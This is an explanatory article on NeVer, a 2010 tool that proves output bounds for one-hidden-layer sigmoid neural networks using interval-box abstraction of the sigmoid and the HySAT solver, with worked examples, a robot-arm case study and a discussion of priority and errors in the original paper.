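# NeVer and the abstraction-refinement verification of multilayer perceptrons

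## Neural networks, output bounds and the robot-arm test case

NeVer, short for "Neural networks Verifier", is a computer program that proves limits on the output of small neural networks. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, both then at the University of Genoa, presented it in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). A user supplies training data and an interval. NeVer trains a network and then tries to prove that none of the infinitely many permitted inputs can push its output outside the interval. Such a proof matters when any out-of-range output is unacceptable. Pulina and Tacchella mention the reach of an industrial robot, the share of a component in a mixture and the dose of a drug. Their work is part of formal verification, which proves properties of chips and programs mathematically instead of testing for them.

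### The network and its training

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass numbers forward through layers of simple units, the neurons, without loops. NeVer's have a single hidden layer between input and output. With n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, hidden neuron j first forms a weighted sum,

yⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ,

and then applies the logistic function, or sigmoid, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)). This is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at r = 0. The output neuron adds up the results with weights of its own:

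ν(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ σ(Σᵢ aⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ) + d.

A small example with one input and two hidden neurons is ν(x) = σ(x + 2) − σ(x − 2). Each sigmoid always increases with x, but their difference is a bump that is about 0.76 at x = 0 and under 0.05 by x = 5. With enough neurons, sums of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, so having a single hidden layer is less restrictive than it looks.

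Training means choosing the weights a and c and the constants b and d using examples that each pair an input with its correct output. The standard method, back-propagation, runs all the examples through the network, measures the total error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. One such round is called an epoch. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a deterministic function.

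Generalization error is a network's error on inputs outside its training set. Pulina and Tacchella estimate it by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of the k examples (xᵢ, tᵢ), they train a network ν⁽ⁱ⁾ on all the others and compute the difference between the true value tᵢ and the network's output ν⁽ⁱ⁾(xᵢ). The estimate is the root mean square of these differences, √((1/k) Σᵢ (tᵢ − ν⁽ⁱ⁾(xᵢ))²).

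### The property, and why testing cannot establish it

Let each input range over a closed interval, so that the permitted input vectors fill a box I. Given safety bounds l and h, the network is safe in Pulina and Tacchella's sense if

for every x in I, ν(x) lies in [l, h].

This is a modest demand. A network that outputs 0 whatever the input is perfectly safe for any interval around 0, and useless.

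Since σ stays between 0 and 1, the output always lies between d plus the sum of the negative cⱼ and d plus the sum of the positive cⱼ. For the bump above, this gives [−1, 1], whereas the true values lie between 0 and 0.762. The estimate is loose because it allows one sigmoid to be 1 while the other is 0, which no single x can produce. Proving that the bump stays within [−0.1, 0.8] requires a tighter bound.

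Testing sample inputs cannot prove that a network's output stays within its bounds. A single sample that breaks the bounds disproves the claim, but any number of harmless samples leaves the points between them unchecked. If the bad inputs fill one millionth of the input box, 100,000 random samples have about a 90 percent chance of missing them all. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", which applies fully to a function on a continuous domain.

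### Why the exponential is awkward

One could instead treat the property as a mathematical statement and let a computer decide it exactly. This would work in principle if the formula for ν contained only addition and multiplication, because Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the ordered field of real numbers. He also asked whether such an algorithm exists when the exponential function is allowed, and the question is still open. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof that it does, but like Macintyre and Wilkie in 1996 they have to assume Schanuel's conjecture. The conjecture states that if the numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then among these numbers and their exponentials there are n that together satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational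 coefficients. D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still treat it as unproved.

The difficulty lies in exact ties, because computing finitely many decimal places cannot confirm that two expressions are equal, although it will eventually separate two numbers that differ.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved that exact verification of networks built from sigmoids and a few related functions is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, which is Tarski's question and still open. This corrects a detail in the 2010 paper, where Pulina and Tacchella justify their approach by calling the theories of such functions undecidable. The undecidability theorem that Isac and colleagues cite covers real arithmetic with both the exponential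 and the sine. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on neural networks that control physical systems, proves that for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, like NeVer's, it is decidable which outputs the network can reach, under mild assumptions on the weights. It also points out that the general problem becomes decidable if every constraint is given a small slack δ, which removes exact ties.

So no known theorem rules out an exact treatment of the networks NeVer handled. Pulina and Tacchella also avoided one because the computation for a realistic network could be prohibitive even with rational approximations in place of real numbers, and that reason has held up better.

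### Abstraction, solvers and counterexamples

NeVer avoids exact reasoning about σ by working on an abstraction, a coarser model of the network. The trained network, called the concrete network, maps an input vector to a number, while the abstract network maps a box of inputs to an interval. The abstraction is consistent if that interval contains every value the concrete network takes on the box, though it may contain other values too. In that case, if the interval lies inside [l, h], so do all the concrete network's outputs on the box. NeVer builds the abstract network by covering the curve of σ with small rectangles, whose width the user can set.

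The checking falls to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a Boolean combination of constraints has a solution. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, explain the usual design with a small example:

x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0.

The solver first replaces each inequality with a letter, which gives "A and (B or C) and not B". A purely logical search finds that this formula holds when A and C are true and B is false. A second component then checks whether the inequalities x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0 can all hold together. They can, for instance with x = 1 and y = 0, so the solver reports a solution. If they had conflicted, the solver would have added the reason for the conflict to the formula and searched again.

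To verify a network, one gives the solver the negation of the property: the input lies in I, and the output is below l or above h. If these constraints have no solution, the property holds. Any solution is a counterexample, an input whose output is out of bounds. Because NeVer checks the abstract network, a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that the concrete network's output for that input is within the bounds. Most of NeVer's machinery is for handling spurious counterexamples.

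### The robot arm

All the experiments in the 2010 paper concern the Unimate PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six rotating joints. Forward kinematics is the calculation of the position of the arm's working end from the joint angles. Pulina and Tacchella trained an MLP to predict one coordinate of that position, in metres from the centre of the workspace, from the six angles in radians. A simulator supplied 141 examples, all with the coordinate between −0.35 m and 0.35 m. They regard this range as safe for motion and count any prediction outside it as a misbehavior. The network they verified has three hidden neurons and 25 parameters, made up of 18 input weights, three output weights and four constants. Training it for 500 epochs takes 0.64 seconds.

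The blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016) objects that the arm's position could be calculated analytically, without machine learning. That is true, but it also makes the arm a good test. The simulator can compute the correct answer for any input the verifier finds, so one can measure the network's error there as well as see that its output left the interval.

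The method extends, at least in form, to classification, where a network picks a category instead of predicting a quantity, although the same post expresses doubt that it would work there. A classifier with linear outputs ranks category 1 above category 2 when ν₁(x) − ν₂(x) is positive. If both outputs share the hidden layer, this difference is a weighted sum of the same sigmoids plus a constant, so the ranking can be written as an output bound on a network of the form NeVer accepts. Pulina and Tacchella did not try this in 2010, and the inputs of interesting classifiers, such as images, are far larger than six numbers.

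A more serious concern is that the property covers every combination of joint angles in the box I, including combinations far from any training example. It makes sense as a safety requirement only if the arm's true coordinate stays within ±0.35 m over the whole box, since otherwise even a perfectly accurate network would violate it.

The leave-one-out error for the arm was 0.024 m, about 7 percent of the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe range. Individual errors ranged from 0.000032 m to 0.123 m, with a median of 0.020 m. Pulina and Tacchella note that practitioners would consider this accuracy very satisfactory. Yet they found a set of joint angles for which the network outputs 0.484 m while the simulator gives 0.17 m, an error of 0.314 m, or thirteen times the estimate. Adding the largest recorded error to the simulated position would give only 0.293 m, which is inside the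 safe range. The tightest interval NeVer could prove for this network was ±0.575 m.

The estimate and the bad input can coexist partly because 141 examples cover six dimensions very thinly. A grid with only two values per joint already has 64 points, and one with three has 729. Averaging also hides rare failures. If a network has an error of 0.024 m on most inputs but misses by 0.314 m on one input in a thousand, its overall root mean squared error is √(0.999 × 0.024² + 0.001 × 0.314²), or only about 0.026 m. The leave-one-out figure does not describe the network under test either, since it comes from 141 other networks, each trained on 140 of the examples.

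### The papers, and who came first

Little has been published on the tool. The group's site, Neural Verification, lists the 2010 conference paper, a 2011 journal article on the tool, and a conference comparison of SMT solvers on neural-network problems, also in 2011. In 2012 Pulina and Tacchella published *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*, a more extensive evaluation of the solvers. According to Leofante and colleagues, this article also extended the range of properties to include sensitivity and bounds over particular regions of the input. The site then lists nothing until 2020. Two later programs from the group, pyNeVer (2021) and NeVer2 (2024), reuse the name.

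In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated formal verification of a machine-learning technique of this kind. Bunel and colleagues instead credit Radoslaw Zakrzewski, whom the 2010 paper does not cite. Zakrzewski worked on aircraft fuel systems at Goodrich Aerospace. His *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001) described a deterministic way to check networks that replace large look-up tables in flight software. His patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, describes the method in full, and the European version, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), gives 16 December 1999 as the date of the original American filing.

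The overlap is considerable. Zakrzewski considers the same one-hidden-layer network, with the logistic function as one of his two standard examples, and a box of inputs. He wants numbers that bound the output over the whole box. His argument rests on the fact that the network cannot change arbitrarily fast. The slope of σ never exceeds ¼, so the output changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input, where

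K = ¼ Σⱼ |cⱼ| √(Σᵢ aⱼᵢ²).

He lays a grid over the box, evaluates the network at every grid point, and averages the outputs at each cell's corners. Within the cell, the output can differ from this average by at most K·D, where D is the largest average distance from a point in the cell to its corners. The lowest and highest cell bounds then hold for the entire box. If they are too loose, he makes the grid finer and repeats.

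For example, the bump function has two input weights of 1 and output weights of 1 and −1, so K = ½. On the box [−10, 10] with a step of 0.1, D is 0.05 and the margin K·D is 0.025. The function stays between 0 and 0.762, so every cell bound falls between −0.025 and 0.787. With 201 evaluations, this proves that the output stays within [−0.1, 0.8], which the free bound could not prove. The method scales poorly because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points. With six inputs, 201 points per axis would require 66 trillion evaluations. Using 21 points per axis reduces this to 86 million, but makes the cells ten times as wide and increases the margin.

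In their survey, Leofante and colleagues defend the priority of the 2010 paper by calling Zakrzewski's approach analytical and NeVer's algorithmic. Two of the survey's four authors built NeVer. The distinction is weaker than they suggest, because Zakrzewski's patent also describes an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. It includes flow charts for programming a digital computer, and its method finishes in a finite number of steps and has a rule for refining the grid.

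Zakrzewski proved an inequality by hand, once, and his program only evaluates the network and plugs in the values, whereas NeVer translates each network into constraints and leaves the proof to a general-purpose solver, which can return a counterexample when the proof fails. Pulina and Tacchella can fairly claim to be the first to apply this sort of automated reasoning to an MLP and the first to try retraining a network on what the verifier finds, but the first formal verification of a neural network was Zakrzewski's. He also went further than they did by including a second procedure in the patent that bounds the difference between the network and the table it replaces, so it would reject the network that always outputs 0.

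## Replacing the sigmoid with interval boxes

NeVer's abstraction depends on how steep the sigmoid can be. Its slope at y is σ(y)(1 − σ(y)), a product of two numbers that add up to 1. Such a product is never more than ¼, and it reaches ¼ only at y = 0, where both numbers are ½. Since the sigmoid also never decreases, over any stretch of length p

0 ≤ σ(y + p) − σ(y) ≤ p/4.

Pulina and Tacchella call p the abstraction parameter. With p = 0.5, the sigmoid can rise by at most 0.125 over each interval of length p. This bound is nearly exact, because the sigmoid rises by 0.1244 over the steepest such interval, from −0.25 to 0.25.

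### The boxes

Grid points at every multiple of p divide the horizontal axis into intervals of width p. A number y lies in the interval that starts at g = p⌊y/p⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Since σ is increasing, σ(y) is at least σ(g), and since its slope is at most 1/4 and y is less than p beyond g, σ(y) is at most σ(g) + p/4. The curve over this interval therefore fits in a box of width p that extends from σ(g) to σ(g) + p/4.

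For a single neuron with p = 0.5 and a weighted sum of y = 1.2, dividing y by p gives 2.4, which rounds down to 2, so g = 1. Since σ(1) = 0.731, the box is [0.731, 0.856], which contains the true value, σ(1.2) = 0.769. Every y from 1 up to but not including 1.5 gets the same box.

Continuing this in both directions would take infinitely many boxes, most of them over parts of the curve that are almost flat. On the right, the tops of the boxes would also rise above 1, which σ never reaches. Pulina and Tacchella therefore use a single box for each tail. Let t = ln(4/p − 1), the point where σ(t) = 1 − p/4. By symmetry, σ(−t) = p/4. Inputs up to −t get the interval [0, p/4], and inputs from t onwards get [1 − p/4, 1]. For p = 0.5, the cut-offs are at ±1.946, with eight boxes between them, or ten in all. The total rises to 178 boxes for p = 0.05 and 2,676 for p = 0.005.

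When the network's input varies over a box, each neuron's weighted sum varies over an interval [u, v]. The abstract sigmoid σ̃ₚ maps that interval to another. Since σ is increasing, u determines the lower end of the result and v the upper end. This gives the following cases for p below 2 (at p = 2 the two cut-offs meet at 0).

| Position of [u, v] | Result of σ̃ₚ | Example with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
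| v ≤ −t | [0, p/4] | [−3, −2] gives [0, 0.125] |
| u ≤ −t < v < t | [0, σ(p⌊v/p⌋) + p/4] | [−3, 0.3] gives [0, 0.625] |
| −t < u and v < t | [σ(p⌊u/p⌋), σ(p⌊v/p⌋) + p/4] | [0.3, 1.2] gives [0.5, 0.856] |
| −t < u < t ≤ v | [σ(p⌊u/p⌋), 1] | [0.3, 4] gives [0.5, 1] |
| t ≤ u | [1 − p/4, 1] | [2, 4] gives [0.875, 1] |
| u ≤ −t and t ≤ v | [0, 1] | [−3, 4] gives [0, 1] |

Equation 13 of the 2010 paper has only the first five rows. It omits the interval that reaches into both tails, for which [0, 1] is the natural value. The printed formula also appears to lack the p in front of the rounding brackets, which must be a slip. Without the p, y = 1.2 would give σ(2) = 0.881 and a box from 0.881 to 1.006, which misses the true value of 0.769. Pulina and Tacchella state that their abstraction encloses the curve by construction, but this is true only if the formula uses the grid point p⌊y/p⌋.

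### From sets to intervals and back

This approach is based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. Abstract interpretation replaces a set of possible values, which may be infinite and irregular, with a simpler description that is easy to calculate with, in this case an interval.

Two maps connect the sets with the intervals. Abstraction, written α, takes a set of numbers to the smallest interval that contains it, so {0.2, 0.7, 0.9} becomes [0.2, 0.9]. Concretization, written γ, takes an interval to the set of all the numbers in it. Applying α and then γ to a set can add members, such as 0.5 in this example, but never loses one, which is the property that matters most for verification. Applying γ and then α to an interval returns the same interval. Both maps also preserve containment, so if one set contains another, its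 interval contains the other's. A pair of maps with these properties is called a Galois connection.

α treats each coordinate of an input vector separately. It turns the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1) into the full unit square, which also contains (0, 1), so the fact that the two coordinates were equal is lost. Any method that describes several related quantities with separate intervals loses the relationships between them. This also happens inside the network, where all the hidden neurons depend on the same inputs.

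### Why the abstract network encloses the real one

Pulina and Tacchella define the abstract network by writing the formula for ν again with intervals in place of numbers:

ν̃ₚ([x]) = Σⱼ cⱼ σ̃ₚ(Σᵢ aⱼᵢ [xᵢ] + bⱼ) + d.

Here [x] stands for a list of intervals, one for each input. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. Multiplying an interval by a number multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the number is negative, so −2 times [1, 3] is [−6, −2].

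Consistency means that for every set X of permitted inputs, γ(ν̃ₚ(α(X))) contains all the outputs of ν on X. To prove this, take any x in X. Each coordinate xᵢ lies in its interval, because the box α(X) contains every point of X. The interval for neuron j's weighted sum then contains the true sum yⱼ, since interval addition and multiplication cover every combination of values from their input intervals. By the box argument, σ̃ₚ turns this interval into one that contains σ(yⱼ). The last step multiplies these intervals by the weights cⱼ and adds the products and d, so by the same rules of interval arithmetic, the final interval contains ν(x).

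The bump function from earlier, ν(x) = σ(x + 2) − σ(x − 2), illustrates the calculation. When x ranges over [0, 0.4] and p = 0.5, the first neuron's sum ranges over [2, 2.4]. This is in the right-hand tail, so the neuron's output interval is [0.875, 1]. The second neuron's sum ranges over [−2, −1.6]. The lower end is in the left-hand tail and the upper end is in the box that starts at −2, so the output interval is [0, 0.244]. Subtracting gives [0.631, 1], which contains the true output range of about [0.749, 0.762] but is much wider.

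*Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post about the NeVer paper, calls the approximation sound but not complete, meaning it never proves a false bound but can fail to prove a true one. For example, the bump stays below 0.8 on [0, 0.4], but the interval [0.631, 1] is too wide to prove it.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer stores σ(1) only to a limited number of digits, so a strict implementation has to round the bottom of each interval down and the top up. Pulina and Tacchella do not discuss this rounding. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, round this way in the sigmoid routine they added to the successor of NeVer's solver.

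Pulina and Tacchella require the abstract output to lie within [l, h] for every list of intervals inside the input box I. Taken literally, this includes I itself, where the method gives its loosest bounds. For the bump on [−10, 10] with p = 0.5, both neurons return [0, 1] and the output interval is [−1, 1], no better than the free bound. Smaller values of p barely change this. But a proof of safety only needs to divide I into pieces, which can be as small as single points, and show that the output interval for each piece lies within [l, h].

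### How far the abstract output can stray

At a single input x, every neuron receives one exact number yⱼ. The abstract sigmoid then returns an interval that contains σ(yⱼ) and has a height of exactly p/4, in the tails as well as in the middle. Any value zⱼ from that interval is therefore within p/4 of σ(yⱼ). If the abstract network uses these values, its output differs from the true one by Σⱼ cⱼ(zⱼ − σ(yⱼ)), so

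|abstract output − ν(x)| ≤ (p/4) Σⱼ |cⱼ|.

The 2010 paper does not state this bound, but it follows directly from the definitions. The right-hand side is also the exact width of the output interval at any single input.

For the bump, Σ|cⱼ| = 2 and the bound is p/2. With p = 0.5, the output interval at x = 0 is [0.75, 1], which extends well above an upper safety bound of 0.8. With p = 0.05, it is [0.749, 0.774]. The true output always lies between 0 and 0.762, and the error is now at most 0.025, so p = 0.05 is small enough to prove the bounds [−0.1, 0.8] at every input.

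In general, if the true output stays at least m away from both safety bounds, any p up to 4m/Σ|cⱼ| is small enough. If the output touches a bound, m is zero and the formula gives no usable p. The interval at that input will usually extend past the bound however fine the boxes are, so replacing the exponential function with boxes usually makes it impossible to prove safety in this case.

The calculation changes when the input is a box instead of a point. If neuron j's weighted sum varies by wⱼ over the input box, the height of its interval is at most wⱼ/4 + p/2, and the output interval is at most

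Σⱼ |cⱼ| (wⱼ/4 + p/2)

wide. Reducing p shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks only when one cuts the input box into smaller pieces, so a verifier has to do both.

Zakrzewski's grid relies on the same slope limit but has to cover every input dimension. NeVer's grid covers only the weighted sum entering each neuron's sigmoid, so a hidden neuron with 600 inputs needs the same ten boxes at p = 0.5 as one with six inputs. The solver must still search the high-dimensional input box for violations.

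Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove a bound of the same kind for networks with any number of layers. The total error is at most a weighted sum of the errors at the individual neurons. With one hidden layer the weights are |cⱼ|, and an error of p/4 at each neuron gives the bound above. They warn that their bound is often loose because it assumes that each error passes through later neurons at the steepest slope those neurons can have, and because it takes absolute values, so errors of opposite sign never cancel. Only the lack of cancellation affects NeVer's networks, because no further sigmoids come after the boxes.

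The 2010 design applies the same p to all neurons, which wastes boxes because the error bound is a weighted sum. Suppose one neuron has an output weight of 10 and another has 0.1. At p = 0.5 the error bound is 1.263. Halving the box width for both neurons reduces it to 0.631, but halving it for the first neuron alone already gives 0.638. The extra boxes for the second neuron barely lower the bound and still enlarge the solver's problem. Schwartz and colleagues avoid this by fixing the total number of pieces for the network and working out how many each neuron should get.

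### Flat boxes, not sloped lines

Later papers often classify this abstraction as linear approximation. Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, cite Pulina and Tacchella as earlier users of "piecewise linearization", and Schwartz and colleagues call the method piecewise affine abstraction, though they then describe the intervals correctly. NeVer's boxes have no slope, whereas these labels suggest a chain of sloped line segments that follows the curve. Grundt and colleagues more accurately describe the abstraction as "piecewise interval boxes of fixed width".

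The confusion probably comes from the 2010 paper's own phrase, "Boolean combinations of linear arithmetic constraints", which describes the form of the constraints and not the shape of the approximation. If y is what enters the sigmoid and z is what comes out, the box from the earlier example is the statement

if 1 ≤ y < 1.5, then 0.731 ≤ z ≤ 0.856.

Each inequality is linear because it compares a variable with a constant. Ten such statements describe the whole sigmoid at p = 0.5. Within a box, z does not depend on y. For example, y = 1 with z = 0.85 and y = 1.49 with z = 0.74 both satisfy the constraint, although the real sigmoid gives a higher output for the higher input.

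Sloped segments follow the sigmoid more closely than NeVer's boxes do. Dutta and colleagues use such segments, each with an error band around it. For inputs between 1 and 1.5, a straight line joining two points on the curve stays within about 0.003 of it, whereas NeVer's box is 0.125 high.

Even flat boxes could have been tighter. The sigmoid's highest value on a stretch is σ(g + p), so the top of the box could be there instead of at σ(g) + p/4. Grundt and colleagues use this lower top in a version of the abstraction they wrote for comparison, with boxes 0.5 wide between −8 and 8 and one unbounded box at each end. Between 1.5 and 2, their box is 0.063 high, half the height of NeVer's. They need 34 boxes where NeVer has ten because their grid extends much further into the tails, not because the tops are tighter, which requires no additional boxes.

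### Does a smaller p always help?

Pulina and Tacchella incorrectly claim that whenever p is smaller than q, the interval σ̃ₚ returns lies inside the one σ̃_q returns for the same input. If they were right, refinement could only improve the approximation.

For y = 0.54 and p = 0.5, the grid point below y is 0.5 and the box is [0.622, 0.747]. With p = 0.55, the grid point below y is 0 and the box is [0.5, 0.6375]. Both boxes contain the true value of 0.632, as they must, but neither lies inside the other. The finer box is shorter, at 0.125 against 0.1375, but the coarser box gives a much better upper limit. The finer box is higher because 0.54 is just above a grid point on the finer grid and just below one on the coarser grid.

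This can decide whether a proof succeeds. The smallest possible network, ν(x) = σ(x), with x between 0 and 0.54 and safety bounds [0.4, 0.64], is safe because its output never exceeds 0.632. With p = 0.55, one box covers the entire input range and its top is at 0.6375, so the proof succeeds. With p = 0.5, the abstract output can reach 0.747 and the proof fails. The error bound guarantees success only when p is about 0.033 or smaller.

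The claim fails mainly because some grids are not nested, meaning that some points of the coarser grid are missing from the finer one. Halving p each time would nest them, but the claim would still not always hold, because the tail boxes change as well. At p = 0.5, the input y = −1.95 is just inside the left-hand tail and gets [0, 0.125]. At p = 0.25, the tail begins further out, at −2.708, so the same input falls into an ordinary box, [0.119, 0.182], and the upper limit rises by almost half. With nested grids, fixed cut-offs and the tighter upper limits of Grundt and colleagues, the claim would be true, since every fine box would lie inside a coarse one.

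The error in the claim does not invalidate any proof, because consistency holds separately for each p and the argument for it does not depend on comparing two grids. The error bound still shrinks in proportion to p, so a network whose output keeps some distance from the bounds can always be verified with small enough boxes. But refinement does not guarantee steady progress. In Pulina and Tacchella's experiments, NeVer divides p by 1.1 at each refinement. The resulting grids are not nested, so a refinement can loosen the interval at some inputs while tightening it at others. NeVer stops at its first successful proof, so it cannot lose one it has already found, but a run that starts at p = 0.5 may need many refinements to prove what a run starting at p = 0.55 would prove immediately.

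## How the HySAT solver checks the abstract network

Once p is fixed, NeVer uses HySAT to check whether the abstract network can leave the safety bounds anywhere in the input box. The University of Oldenburg's *HySAT* page describes the program as a satisfiability checker for Boolean combinations of arithmetic constraints. Unlike many other solvers, it also accepts non-linear constraints with functions such as the exponential. Fränzle, Herde and colleagues (2007) presented its core algorithm, iSAT, in *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*. The program that replaced HySAT is also named iSAT, and the University of Freiburg lists a further successor, iSAT3.

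### The formula

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show what HySAT receives:

ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(2x − 2), with x between −2 and 2.

Its output is a bump that peaks at x = 0.5, where it reaches 0.462, and it never falls below 0.015. Suppose the safety bounds are [−0.2, 0.7] and p = 0.5. The formula then has six unknowns: the input x, the sums y₁ and y₂ that enter the two neurons, the neurons' outputs z₁ and z₂, and the network's output, out. Three linear equations connect them:

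y₁ = 2x, y₂ = 2x − 2, out = z₁ − z₂.

No equation connects y₁ with z₁, or y₂ with z₂. The boxes do that, with one implication each, such as

if 1 ≤ y₁ < 1.5, then 0.731 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.856.

Ten boxes for each of two neurons make 20 implications. The last constraint is the negation of the safety property:

out < −0.2 or out > 0.7.

HySAT also needs a bounded starting interval for every unknown. The intervals here are [−2, 2] for x, [−4, 4] for y₁, [−6, 2] for y₂, [0, 1] for z₁ and z₂, and [−1, 1] for the output.

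Pulina and Tacchella describe this formula only in words, but Grundt and colleagues write out the implications for their own version of the boxes. For the robot arm's network, which has six inputs and three hidden neurons, the same construction gives 13 unknowns, four equations and, at p = 0.5, 30 implications. HySAT's internal encoding is many times larger.

If HySAT reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, the concrete network is safe too, because the abstraction is consistent. If HySAT reports that the formula is satisfiable, it returns an interval for each unknown, including each input, and NeVer must then check whether this counterexample is spurious.

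### Why a single interval calculation is not enough

The abstract network maps input intervals to an output interval, so it can be evaluated once on the whole input range without the solver, but the resulting interval can be too wide to be useful. For the two-neuron network, y₁ ranges over [−4, 4] and y₂ over [−6, 2]. At p = 0.5 each neuron returns [0, 1], as with the earlier bump on its whole range, so the difference is [−1, 1].

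Finer boxes barely help, because the result tends to [σ(−4) − σ(2), σ(4) − σ(−6)], or [−0.863, 0.980], as p shrinks towards zero. The upper end combines the first neuron's output at x = 2 with the second neuron's output at x = −2. The calculation treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although the same x determines both. This is known as the dependency problem in interval arithmetic. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* illustrates it for neurons that output max(0, y) instead of a sigmoid. In its example, the output interval is [0, 5], but an output of 5 would require one neuron to have the value 5 while another has the value 6, which no permitted input can produce. The overestimation can become much worse with more layers.

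Cutting the input range into pieces restores the link between the neurons. If one cuts [−2, 2] at every multiple of 0.25, and each piece stops just short of the next cut, the abstract output over the 16 pieces stays between −0.125 and 0.625. This proves the bounds [−0.2, 0.7] with the same coarse boxes that gave [−1, 1] in a single pass. A simple loop could do this for one input, but six inputs with 16 pieces each would make 16.8 million combinations, so it helps to have a program that cuts only where it must and discards large regions without cutting them.

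Read literally, Equation 10 of the 2010 paper requires even the single-pass interval to fit within the safety bounds. HySAT would then be redundant, because a larger input interval never gives a smaller output interval, so one evaluation on the whole box would be enough to check every smaller one. The requirement makes sense if each input is one unknown number, as in the formula above, and the intervals are only the solver's record of the values that number could still take.

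### Narrowing the intervals

HySAT shrinks these intervals by interval constraint propagation, which removes values that cannot satisfy a constraint. To make this easy, it first breaks every equation into primitive constraints with one operation each, adding auxiliary unknowns where needed. For example, the equation y₂ = 2x − 2 becomes h = 2x and y₂ = h − 2.

*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015), which uses iSAT3 on a network that balances a pole on a cart, gives a small example. Suppose h = x + y, with h in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10]. Working forward, x + y lies in [5, 13], so h shrinks to [5, 9]. Working backward, y = h − x lies in [2, 8], so y shrinks to [4, 8]. The interval for x does not change. Whenever an interval shrinks, the solver rechecks the other constraints that contain the same unknown, and it continues until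 the intervals stop changing or the changes are too small to matter.

HySAT handles the implications with a rule from Boolean solving. An implication such as "if 1 ≤ y < 1.5, then 0.731 ≤ z ≤ 0.856" means the same as "y < 1, or y ≥ 1.5, or 0.731 ≤ z ≤ 0.856". If the current intervals rule out all but one of these alternatives, the remaining one must hold.

Suppose the solver must determine whether a single neuron with output σ(2x), x in [−2, 2] and p = 0.5 can output at least 0.8. The sum y = 2x starts in [−4, 4], and z must lie in [0.8, 1]. In the left-hand tail, z is at most 0.125, so y cannot be there. The lower end of y's interval moves up to the next box, whose top is 0.244, so y cannot be there either. The solver eliminates seven boxes this way, the last of which spans y from 0.5 to 1 and has its top at 0.747. The next box reaches 0.856, so the process stops at y ≥ 1. Backward propagation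 through y = 2x then gives x ≥ 0.5.

The true limit is x ≥ ½ ln 4, or about 0.693. The ten boxes have therefore removed 2.5 of the 2.69 units of input range that an exact calculation would remove, which is good for such a coarse approximation. But any solution the solver finds between 0.5 and 0.693 is false. At x = 0.6, for instance, y is 1.2 and the box allows any z up to 0.856, so the solver can accept z = 0.8, although the real sigmoid gives 0.769. If HySAT halves the remaining interval [0.5, 2] three times and keeps the lower half each time, it arrives at [0.5, 0.6875], where every solution is false but no constraint in the formula rules them out.

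### Splitting, conflicts and learning

When propagation stalls, HySAT splits the interval of one unknown in two and continues with one half. If some interval then becomes empty, that half contains no solution, and the solver goes back and searches elsewhere.

The following table traces one possible search for an output above 0.7 in the two-neuron network. It starts from x in [−2, 2].

| Step | Reasoning | Remaining x |
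|---|---|---|
| Propagate to the first neuron | out > 0.7 and z₂ ≥ 0 require z₁ > 0.7, so y₁ ≥ 0.5 | [0.25, 2] |
| Propagate to the second neuron | out > 0.7 and z₁ ≤ 1 require z₂ < 0.3, so y₂ < −0.5 | from 0.25 to below 0.75 |
| Split at 0.5 and take the lower half | z₁ ≤ 0.747 and z₂ ≥ 0.182, so out ≤ 0.565 | none |
| Take the upper half | z₁ ≤ 0.856 and z₂ ≥ 0.269, so out ≤ 0.587 | none |

HySAT needs only one split, where the simple loop needed 16 pieces. Before any splitting, propagation removed seven eighths of the input range by working backward from the forbidden output, which plain interval evaluation cannot do because it only runs forward. The split then let the solver place each sum in a single box. The search for an output below −0.2 also fails, since the abstract output never goes below −0.125, so HySAT can report that the formula is unsatisfiable.

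After each conflict, the solver works out which assumptions caused it and adds the result to the formula as a new constraint. From the failure of the lower half it can learn

out ≤ 0.7 or x ≥ 0.5.

The new constraint leaves out the lower limit of 0.25 on x because that limit follows from out > 0.7. In this small search the constraint only directs the solver to the upper half. In a larger search, with many inputs and splits, it would rule out x < 0.5 in every later branch that requires an output above 0.7, whatever the values of the other inputs. The solver can also jump back over several splits if they did not contribute to the conflict.

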